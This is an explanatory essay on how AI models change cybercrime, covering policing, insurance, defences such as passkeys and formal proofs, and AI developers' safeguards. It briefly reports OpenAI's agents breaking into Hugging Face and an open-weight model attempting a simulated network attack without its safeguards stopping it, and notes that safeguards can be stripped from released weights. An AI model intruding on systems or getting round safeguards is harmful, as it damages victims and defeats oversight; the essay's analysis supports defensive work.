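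Booters also depend on legitimate companies, any of which can make their business harder. PayPal closed booters' accounts in 2017, which cut their revenue and pushed them towards cryptocurrency. Britain's National Crime Agency sent Google at least 25 removal requests between April and August 2024, and booters have since almost disappeared from search results. The agency also ran fake booters that invited customers to register and then warned them about the law. But operators can prepare for a takedown. *DDoS Hide & Seek* found that the booter that came back so quickly after the FBI's 2018 seizures had registered its new address six months earlier.

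The police lose this advantage if attackers run AI models on their own computers. If 10,000 people rent attacks from ten suppliers, arresting the suppliers could interrupt all of them, at least for a few weeks. Ten arrests would stop only ten people if each of the 10,000 had a private copy of a capable AI model.

These attackers would still leave evidence, because they have to connect to the victim's network and many need somebody else's help to collect money. Beginners may also be careless, like the booter customers who didn't hide their addresses. But the police would have to investigate each attacker separately, and they only have enough staff to do that for a small fraction of them.

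### Do warnings deter young beginners?

British police try to reach young people before they become serious criminals. Officers send warning letters, visit homes and invite teenagers to workshops about the law and careers in computer security. Tech Monitor reported from the National Crime Agency's 2022 figures that the median age of those referred to the agency's prevention team was 15, and the youngest was nine.

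The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) followed 1,041 of these people, who were referred between December 2017 and April 2025. Only six (0.58%) had a later proven offence under the Computer Misuse Act, and 144 (13.8%) had a later proven offence of any kind.

The agency compares the 0.58% with a rate of 1.14% for persistent hacking among British teenagers, and concludes that its participants reoffended about half as often. This comparison is weak because the teenagers reported their own behaviour, whereas the police had to prove the participants' offences, and they prove very few. The margin of error for the 0.58% also runs from 0.3% to 1.3%, which includes the teenagers' 1.14%.

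The figure for all crime is more encouraging, because the police solve other crimes more often. Among under-18s, 15% had a later proven offence, compared with a national reoffending rate of 33% within one year. But the national rate covers young people already punished or cautioned by the justice system, while the police can refer a curious teenager with no record to the programme. The agency calls its findings descriptive and doesn't claim that the programme caused the low rates.

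*An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention* (Bada, Hutchings and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people who had received a letter, visit or workshop from the police. Recipients reported offending less afterwards, but those who attended workshops did no better than those who received only letters or visits. People who thought arrest was likely, or punishment severe, did not offend significantly less than others. The survey went to only 182 people and relied on their memory and honesty. Many teenagers also give up crime as they get older even without police contact, so the researchers recommend a randomised trial.

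If the warnings don't work through fear of punishment, they may work by telling people that what they are doing is illegal or by showing them a legitimate career. AI doesn't make either less useful. But it could make the young people harder to find. British police have often found them among the customers of a seized service, and a teenager who runs a program at home won't be on a customer list. A beginner with an AI agent might also do serious damage on the first attempt, before anyone can intervene.

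### Judging attackers by their technique

Investigators identify attackers by comparing their malware, servers and working methods with those of known groups. They also treat advanced or varied techniques as a sign that an attacker is dangerous and perhaps works for a state. That inference is reasonable only if novices rarely manage to use such techniques.

Suppose that 20 expert groups and 2,000 novices each carry out one attack. All the experts use a certain advanced technique, and so does one novice in 1,000. Investigators will see the technique 22 times, and experts will have carried out 20 of those attacks, or 91%. If AI then lets 5% of novices use it, investigators will see it 120 times, and experts will have carried out only 17% of those attacks. The technique will have become poor evidence that an attacker is an expert, even though the experts are as active as before.

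Guru and colleagues found signs of this among the accounts Anthropic had banned. The typical account used AI for 16 attack techniques, which they say might have indicated a mature, well-funded operation five years ago. The number of techniques correlated only weakly with an account's risk score (0.27), and Anthropic's measure of technical skill correlated little better with it. The state-sponsored spies Anthropic caught in 2025 used 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more.

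This evidence is limited because Anthropic could see what its users asked for, whereas an investigator usually sees only what an attacker left on the victim's computers. The risk scores also measure how worrying an account was, not who was behind it.

Investigators made this kind of mistake before AI. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, somebody broke into US military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but the culprits were two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli who had been advising them.

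Other evidence of an attacker's identity doesn't depend on sophistication. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that identifying an attacker is sometimes trivial, for example when stolen data goes to a server and a cryptocurrency wallet whose owner is already known. Vu and colleagues mention a booter operator whom police traced through a Cloudflare service linked to his Google account. Such evidence depends on attackers making mistakes or reusing equipment, and AI could help them avoid both. A state's hackers could also look like amateurs by using the same popular AI model as everyone else.

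### What insurers assume about attacks

An insurer estimates what a typical customer will cost from past claims:

expected cost per customer = chance of a claim × average size of a claim

If 1% of customers claim each year and the average claim is $500,000, claims cost the insurer an average of $5,000 per customer each year. The insurer adds its expenses and some profit to set the price. With 10,000 customers, it should expect about 100 claims a year, costing $50 million. If the claims are independent, the number will usually be between 80 and 120, so the insurer can plan for them.

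The calculation assumes that next year's attackers will resemble last year's. Insurance Thought Leadership's *AI Systems Reshape Cyber Insurance Risk* says that most pricing models assumed attacks would unfold within human and operational limits. The risk-modelling company CyberCube (2026) asks how wrong an insurer could be during a 12-month policy, before the insurer can change the price. If AI doubled the number of attacks just after the 10,000 customers had signed up, the insurer would lose an extra $50 million before it could charge more.

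A single attack that hits every customer would be far worse for the insurer. Suppose all claims come from an attack on shared software that strikes all 10,000 customers about once a century. Each customer still has a 1% chance of a claim in any year, and the average cost is the same, but in the year of the attack the insurer owes $5 billion. Few insurers could survive that, and a price based on recent years without such an attack would not account for the risk.

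Insurers therefore limit what they will pay when many customers suffer losses at once. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Cyber Insurance Exclusions to Expect in 2026* gives the example of a ransomware attack on a popular cloud provider, after which a customer might be paid late or not at all. Cover may be weakest for widespread attacks like this one, which customers are least able to prevent.

Insurers also exclude some attacks by states. After the NotPetya malware hit the drug company Merck in 2017, its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion. Courts in New Jersey ruled for Merck, and the remaining parties settled in 2024. For policies starting from March 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London told its members to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. To apply such an exclusion, an insurer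 has to establish that a state was responsible. If advanced technique no longer points to a state, insurers and policyholders will have more room to dispute who was responsible.

### How policies changed in 2025 and 2026

According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers added specific exclusions for AI and revised policy wording before customers renewed for 2026. Earlier policies had often covered AI risks without mentioning them. The changes affect several kinds of insurance, including cover for company directors and for employment disputes, so a company could have no policy that fully covers a loss involving AI. Much of this probably concerns mistakes made by customers' own AI systems rather than criminals' use of AI.

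Standard cover for attacks changed much less. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson said in an article published by Airmic, an association of risk managers, that cyber policies generally pay out regardless of which tools the attacker used. It saw no evidence that the model was causing immediate changes to the price or structure of policies.

People in the industry disagree about what comes next. Insurance Business' *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage* quotes one specialist who thinks Lloyd's might treat AI-driven attacks as it treats war and ask the whole market to exclude them. In the same article, broker Tom Dryden warns against overstating AI's immediate effect.

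The high cost of the strongest AI models reassures some insurers. In Insurance Business' *Can cyber insurance survive the Mythos shock?*, Alessandro Lezzi of the insurer Beazley said that this cost limits attackers' access to the models, though that could change. RAND's $20 tests suggest that it has already changed for attacks on single unpatched systems, but insurers most fear an attack on software that thousands of their customers share.

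### Does training make experts safe?

Doctors know how to poison people and engineers know how to destroy bridges, but they very rarely do. Schneier argues that people also acquire a moral code during the long process of learning these skills. On this view, someone who gets the same ability from an AI model misses that moral education.

Readers who commented on the essay suggested other reasons. One argued that medicine and engineering attract people who want to do something useful, so they were unlikely to be dangerous even before they trained. Another pointed out that a would-be murderer would need the patience to study for years while hiding dangerous impulses from teachers who can fail them. That reader mentioned a Dutch medical student whose teachers had doubted his fitness to be a doctor, and who later murdered three people. Qualified experts also have a career, an income and a reputation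 to lose.

An even simpler explanation is that experts are a small part of the population. The United States has roughly a million doctors among 340 million people. Suppose one person in a million wanted to poison strangers, and doctors were as likely to want this as anyone else. About 340 people would want to, and about one of them would be a doctor. Murderous doctors would therefore be very rare even if medical training had no moral effect.

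By the same reasoning, giving everyone a doctor's knowledge of poisons would increase the number of capable poisoners from one to 340. That probably exaggerates the danger. As two of the commenters say, people determined to kill can already find a way, and libraries have plenty of information about poisons, but few people could use it.

Research on extremists also counts against Schneier's explanation. In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), the social scientists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog studied members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. Among those who had been to university and whose subject was known, nearly half had studied engineering, several times the expected share. Gambetta and Hertog doubt that the groups recruited engineers mainly for their technical skills. They put more weight on the frustration of engineering graduates who couldn't find the careers their countries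 had promised them, and on a preference for order and certainty that may draw some people to both engineering and extremism.

Terrorist engineers are still extremely rare, since the study found dozens and the world has millions of engineers. But if an engineering education reliably instilled restraint, engineers should be underrepresented among extremists. Schneier could reply that a degree is only the start of professional training, and that many of these people never worked in a profession that could have shaped them. Gambetta and Hertog found one exception, Saudi Arabia, where engineers had good job prospects and were not overrepresented. This fits the idea that people hold back when they have something to lose.

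Having something to lose doesn't always deter people. The convicted police staff had professional training, a code of conduct and jobs at stake, but they still broke the law, and some went to prison. Hutchings told Williamson that they didn't expect to be caught, and that most cybercriminals don't either.

Professional norms have probably protected computers less than hospitals and bridges. Nobody needs a licence to learn hacking. The L0pht showed restraint, but the skilled programmers behind Mirai and Blackhole did not. AI therefore has less of this protection to remove in computing than in medicine or biology, where people have usually had to spend years under supervision before they could do anything very dangerous.

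## Which defences work even when skilled attackers are plentiful?

Defences that remove the opportunity to attack work even when skilled attackers are plentiful. Browser makers did this when they retired plug-ins. Such defences fix the flaw, make a stolen password useless or make lost files replaceable, so an expert attacker gets little further than a novice. Professional restraint stops protecting a computer once enough people who lack that restraint can attack. Refusing to tell people how to attack has the same weakness, because they may learn somewhere else.

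### Login keys that can't be phished

Phishing works because people can type a password, or a code from a text message, into the wrong website. A login key, which can be a small USB device or a passkey on a phone or computer, gives them nothing to type.

When somebody registers a security key with a website, the key creates two linked numbers, gives one to the site and keeps the other secret. At each login the site sends a random number, which the key signs using its secret. The browser adds the site's address to what the key signs, so however convincing a fake site is, the user can't give it a signature that the real site will accept.

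In 2019, Google and researchers from two American universities reported that codes sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones. Nobody who relied solely on login keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study. In 2022, criminals sent similar phishing messages to staff at two technology companies, Twilio and Cloudflare, and some staff at both typed in their passwords. The criminals got into Twilio's systems but not Cloudflare's, which required login keys.

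A USB security key costs roughly $25 to $50, and passkeys are free on most recent phones. A small firm could switch within weeks if its software supports them. Even so, adoption has been slow. Google began offering keys to customers in 2014, but in the British government's 2025 survey only about 40% of businesses required a second login check of any kind.

Attackers may also get around keys by exploiting the process for replacing lost ones. The criminals who attacked the casino company MGM in 2023 reportedly got in by calling its help desk and posing as an employee. If a help desk will replace a key for anyone who sounds like the employee who lost it, a cloned voice may be enough to get one.

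### Automatic updates and safer programming languages

In 2009, the researchers Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei compared how quickly browser users received new versions. Within three weeks, 97% of Chrome users had the latest one, compared with 85% of Firefox users. Chrome updated itself silently, while Firefox asked first. At those rates, a million Chrome users would have 30,000 vulnerable browsers, while a million Firefox users would have 150,000. Users pay nothing for automatic updates, but the updates depend on the maker still producing patches, and makers of old cameras and hospital equipment often don't.

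Memory-safe programming languages prevent one large group of flaws from arising, whereas updates remove flaws after somebody has found them. In older languages such as C, a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch, and attackers can often use such mistakes to take control. Rust, a newer language, rules out most of these mistakes before the program runs.

Google began writing much of the new code for its Android phone system in memory-safe languages. Memory flaws found in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, and their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Better testing may have contributed to the decline. Google left most of the old code alone because flaws are concentrated in recent code. Even so, the improvement took about five years and a large staff of programmers.

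Android's developers have rewritten Binder in Rust. Apps on more than three billion devices use this component to communicate with the system. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* notes that the rewrite removes memory errors by design, but that an attacker might still find a logical error that crashes the phone.

### Backups that attackers can't reach

Even an expert can't erase a disk that is disconnected and locked in a cupboard. In 2017 the NotPetya malware destroyed nearly every copy of the records that the shipping company Maersk needed to run its network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken it offline, and Maersk used it to rebuild the network.

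For a 2024 study, the security company Sophos surveyed almost 3,000 organisations hit by ransomware, and 94% said the attackers had tried to reach their backups. The median recovery cost was $3 million where the attackers succeeded and $375,000 where they failed. The eightfold gap probably exaggerates the benefit of good backups, since organisations that lost theirs may have had weaker defences in general.

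A small firm can start making backups this week with two external drives, alternating which one is connected. A hospital may need months to arrange backups for thousands of machines and practise restoring them. Without practice, staff may discover during an attack that a backup is incomplete. Backups don't help against a criminal who threatens to publish stolen data.

### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

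Programmers often look for flaws by fuzzing, in which software feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing finds many bugs but can't test every possible input. There are 2¹²⁸ possible inputs of just 16 bytes, and trying a billion a second would take about 10²² years.

A machine-checked proof covers every input by reasoning about the program. Somebody writes a specification of exactly what the program must or must not do. A person or an AI model then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. Experts needed about 20 person-years to do this for seL4, an operating system core with fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

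Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that writing proofs is an ideal job for AI, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic and a company called Theorem had used Claude to prove security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse) in a few weeks.

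The guarantee is strong but narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs concern 239 small test programs, each of which feeds data into part of a library. They establish that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for any input under 64 MB. They assume that:

- the program runs on RISC-V, a type of processor;
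- it does one thing at a time and contains all its code in a single file;
- the Linux operating system behaves as it does in the mathematical model;
- the program has a fixed amount of memory.

The proofs don't cover parts of a library that the test programs never reach, and a library could still give a wrong answer without crashing. Most personal computers and phones use other types of processor, so the proofs don't strictly apply to the versions they run. Claude also had to fix bugs in some libraries first, and those fixes help users only once they have the corrected code.

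Within those limits, an attacker's skill makes no difference, because no input would work. The remaining risk is that the specification or the model of the computer is wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how an Anthropic engineer used AI and formal methods to produce 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short instructions. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs but say that it doesn't establish that the code is correct. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary. But Keles, who is very optimistic about the technique, also warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that verified systems can have bugs.

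Keles puts the length of Claude's proofs at a billion lines, which suggests that few organisations could have paid for the project, but everyone who uses the libraries could benefit. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines and planning from the outset how to get people to adopt the verified versions.

### Why did so few people follow the old advice?

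Most of these defences are older than today's AI models. In June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, issued a joint warning about AI, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They told organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, strengthen login and access controls, and prepare for incidents.

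The agencies acknowledged that these actions "are not new, but are now urgent". Schneier points out that people discussed the same measures at the 1998 Senate hearing where the L0pht testified. The agencies' statement includes no estimate of how much any of these measures would help.

Ignoring the advice often made financial sense. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has a 1% chance each year of an attack costing $500,000, and that better security would halve the chance. The improvement saves $2,500 a year on average, so the company won't pay $10,000 a year for it. If AI increases the number of capable attackers and raises the chance of an attack to 10%, the same improvement saves $25,000 a year, so it is worth buying.

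In other cases, the people who could fix the problem didn't suffer from it. The owners of the cameras that Mirai hijacked could still use them, and the makers had already been paid. When the harm falls on others, more attacks give owners and makers little extra reason to act, so regulation or liability may be necessary.

Habit is another reason. A commenter on Schneier's essay asks clients why a computer needs an outside connection, and says their answer usually amounts to "everybody is doing it".

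*Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* (Schneier, 2025) discusses security statistics that Jason Healey and Tarang Jain compiled from many organisations. Healey and Jain found that defenders had made substantial gains against software vulnerabilities and against attackers, but that the harm done had not fallen to match. Schneier suggests that stronger defences may have left "fewer but fiercer predators". If so, much of the progress came from shutting out weaker attackers, and AI could help them return.

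### Keeping AI's hacking ability scarce

Rewriting old software takes years, so AI companies are trying to keep hacking ability scarce in the meantime. The simplest method is to train a model to refuse harmful requests. Half of the participants with AI in RAND's trial had requests refused, which slowed some of them down. But Aguirre and colleagues didn't compare these models with ones that never refuse, so we can't tell from the trial how many attacks refusals prevent.

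Companies can also monitor requests and ban users. According to Guru and colleagues, safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models now automatically block requests for things like ransomware or large-scale data theft. Many other requests are harder to judge, because defenders also need to find flaws and test whether attackers could use them.

Even an accurate filter would block many defenders. Suppose a million people ask a model for help with security and 1,000 of them are attackers. A filter that blocks 95% of the attackers and 1% of everyone else will stop 950 attackers and 9,990 innocent users. Anthropic therefore runs a Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved defenders keep using its models for security work. This should reduce false alarms, but a volunteer who maintains a small project may find it harder to get approval than a security company would.

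Staged release gives defenders a stronger model before the public gets it. Project Glasswing is the best-known example. *Oxide joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Spring, 2026) says that Oxide, which makes servers, joined the project in July and is using Claude Mythos 5 to find and patch flaws in its own code. Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws. Outside security firms help check the findings, and the software's maintainers get time to release a fix before Anthropic publishes the details (Anthropic, 2026).

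A staged release therefore lets maintainers fix flaws permanently while access is still limited. It helps much less if the people with early access find flaws faster than maintainers can fix them.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Schneier doubts that any of these restrictions will work for long, because people can run open-weight models without them. He thinks that having models report malicious users to the authorities could help for "a few months at best". But Hughes and colleagues found evidence in their study of underground forums that safeguards, along with saturated criminal markets, were limiting the growth of new AI-related harms.

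Schneier's claim that open-weight models are "just as good" as the leading ones doesn't fit the test results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long open-weight models take to match the hacking ability of the best closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3. The two organisations use different tests, so the later estimate doesn't necessarily mean the lag has grown.

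A few months is a large gap when models improve quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means that the best closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long:

2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8 and 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July and found that it performed far worse than the strongest American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 also failed to gain full control in any of 41 tests based on flaws in part of the Chrome browser, while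 the strongest models succeeded in an average of 20.

But Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Although the simulated network had no active defenders, the result suggests that anyone with the model can now attack a small, badly protected network without a closed model's restrictions, provided they already have a way in.

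An open-weight model can be dangerous without matching the best closed model. In February 2026 the leading closed models included Anthropic's Opus 4.6, one of the models Claude Code used to solve all of RAND's challenges. By June an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's shorter tasks, though not on its longer simulated attacks. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for about $1,000 per exploit.

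These results support Schneier's view of how long restrictions on any particular ability last. Once an open-weight model has an ability, refusals by closed models no longer keep it scarce. However, each new closed model starts another delay before open-weight models catch up. If that lag stays at about six months, restrictions will keep limiting access to the newest and most dangerous abilities, though they will never protect against those from a year earlier.

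Hughes and colleagues could also be right about the period they studied, which ended in December 2025. Open-weight models were further behind closed ones then, and even the closed chatbots of that year did little to help novices complete a full attack. A criminal whose request was refused had no good alternative. The alternatives have since improved, so a finding that safeguards worked in 2025 is weak evidence that they still do. New forum data could help settle this if researchers recorded which models criminals used and whether refusals made them switch or give up.

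Developers of open-weight models can delay release too. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's files in August while it finished safety work. The delay gave defenders more time, but once the files are public, anyone who has them can remove the safeguards.

Permanently withholding such models would also hurt defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can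 change its own.

In four to seven months, a hospital could issue login keys, disconnect some old machines and practise restoring its backups. It could not replace every outdated scanner, and its suppliers could not rewrite their software in a safer language.
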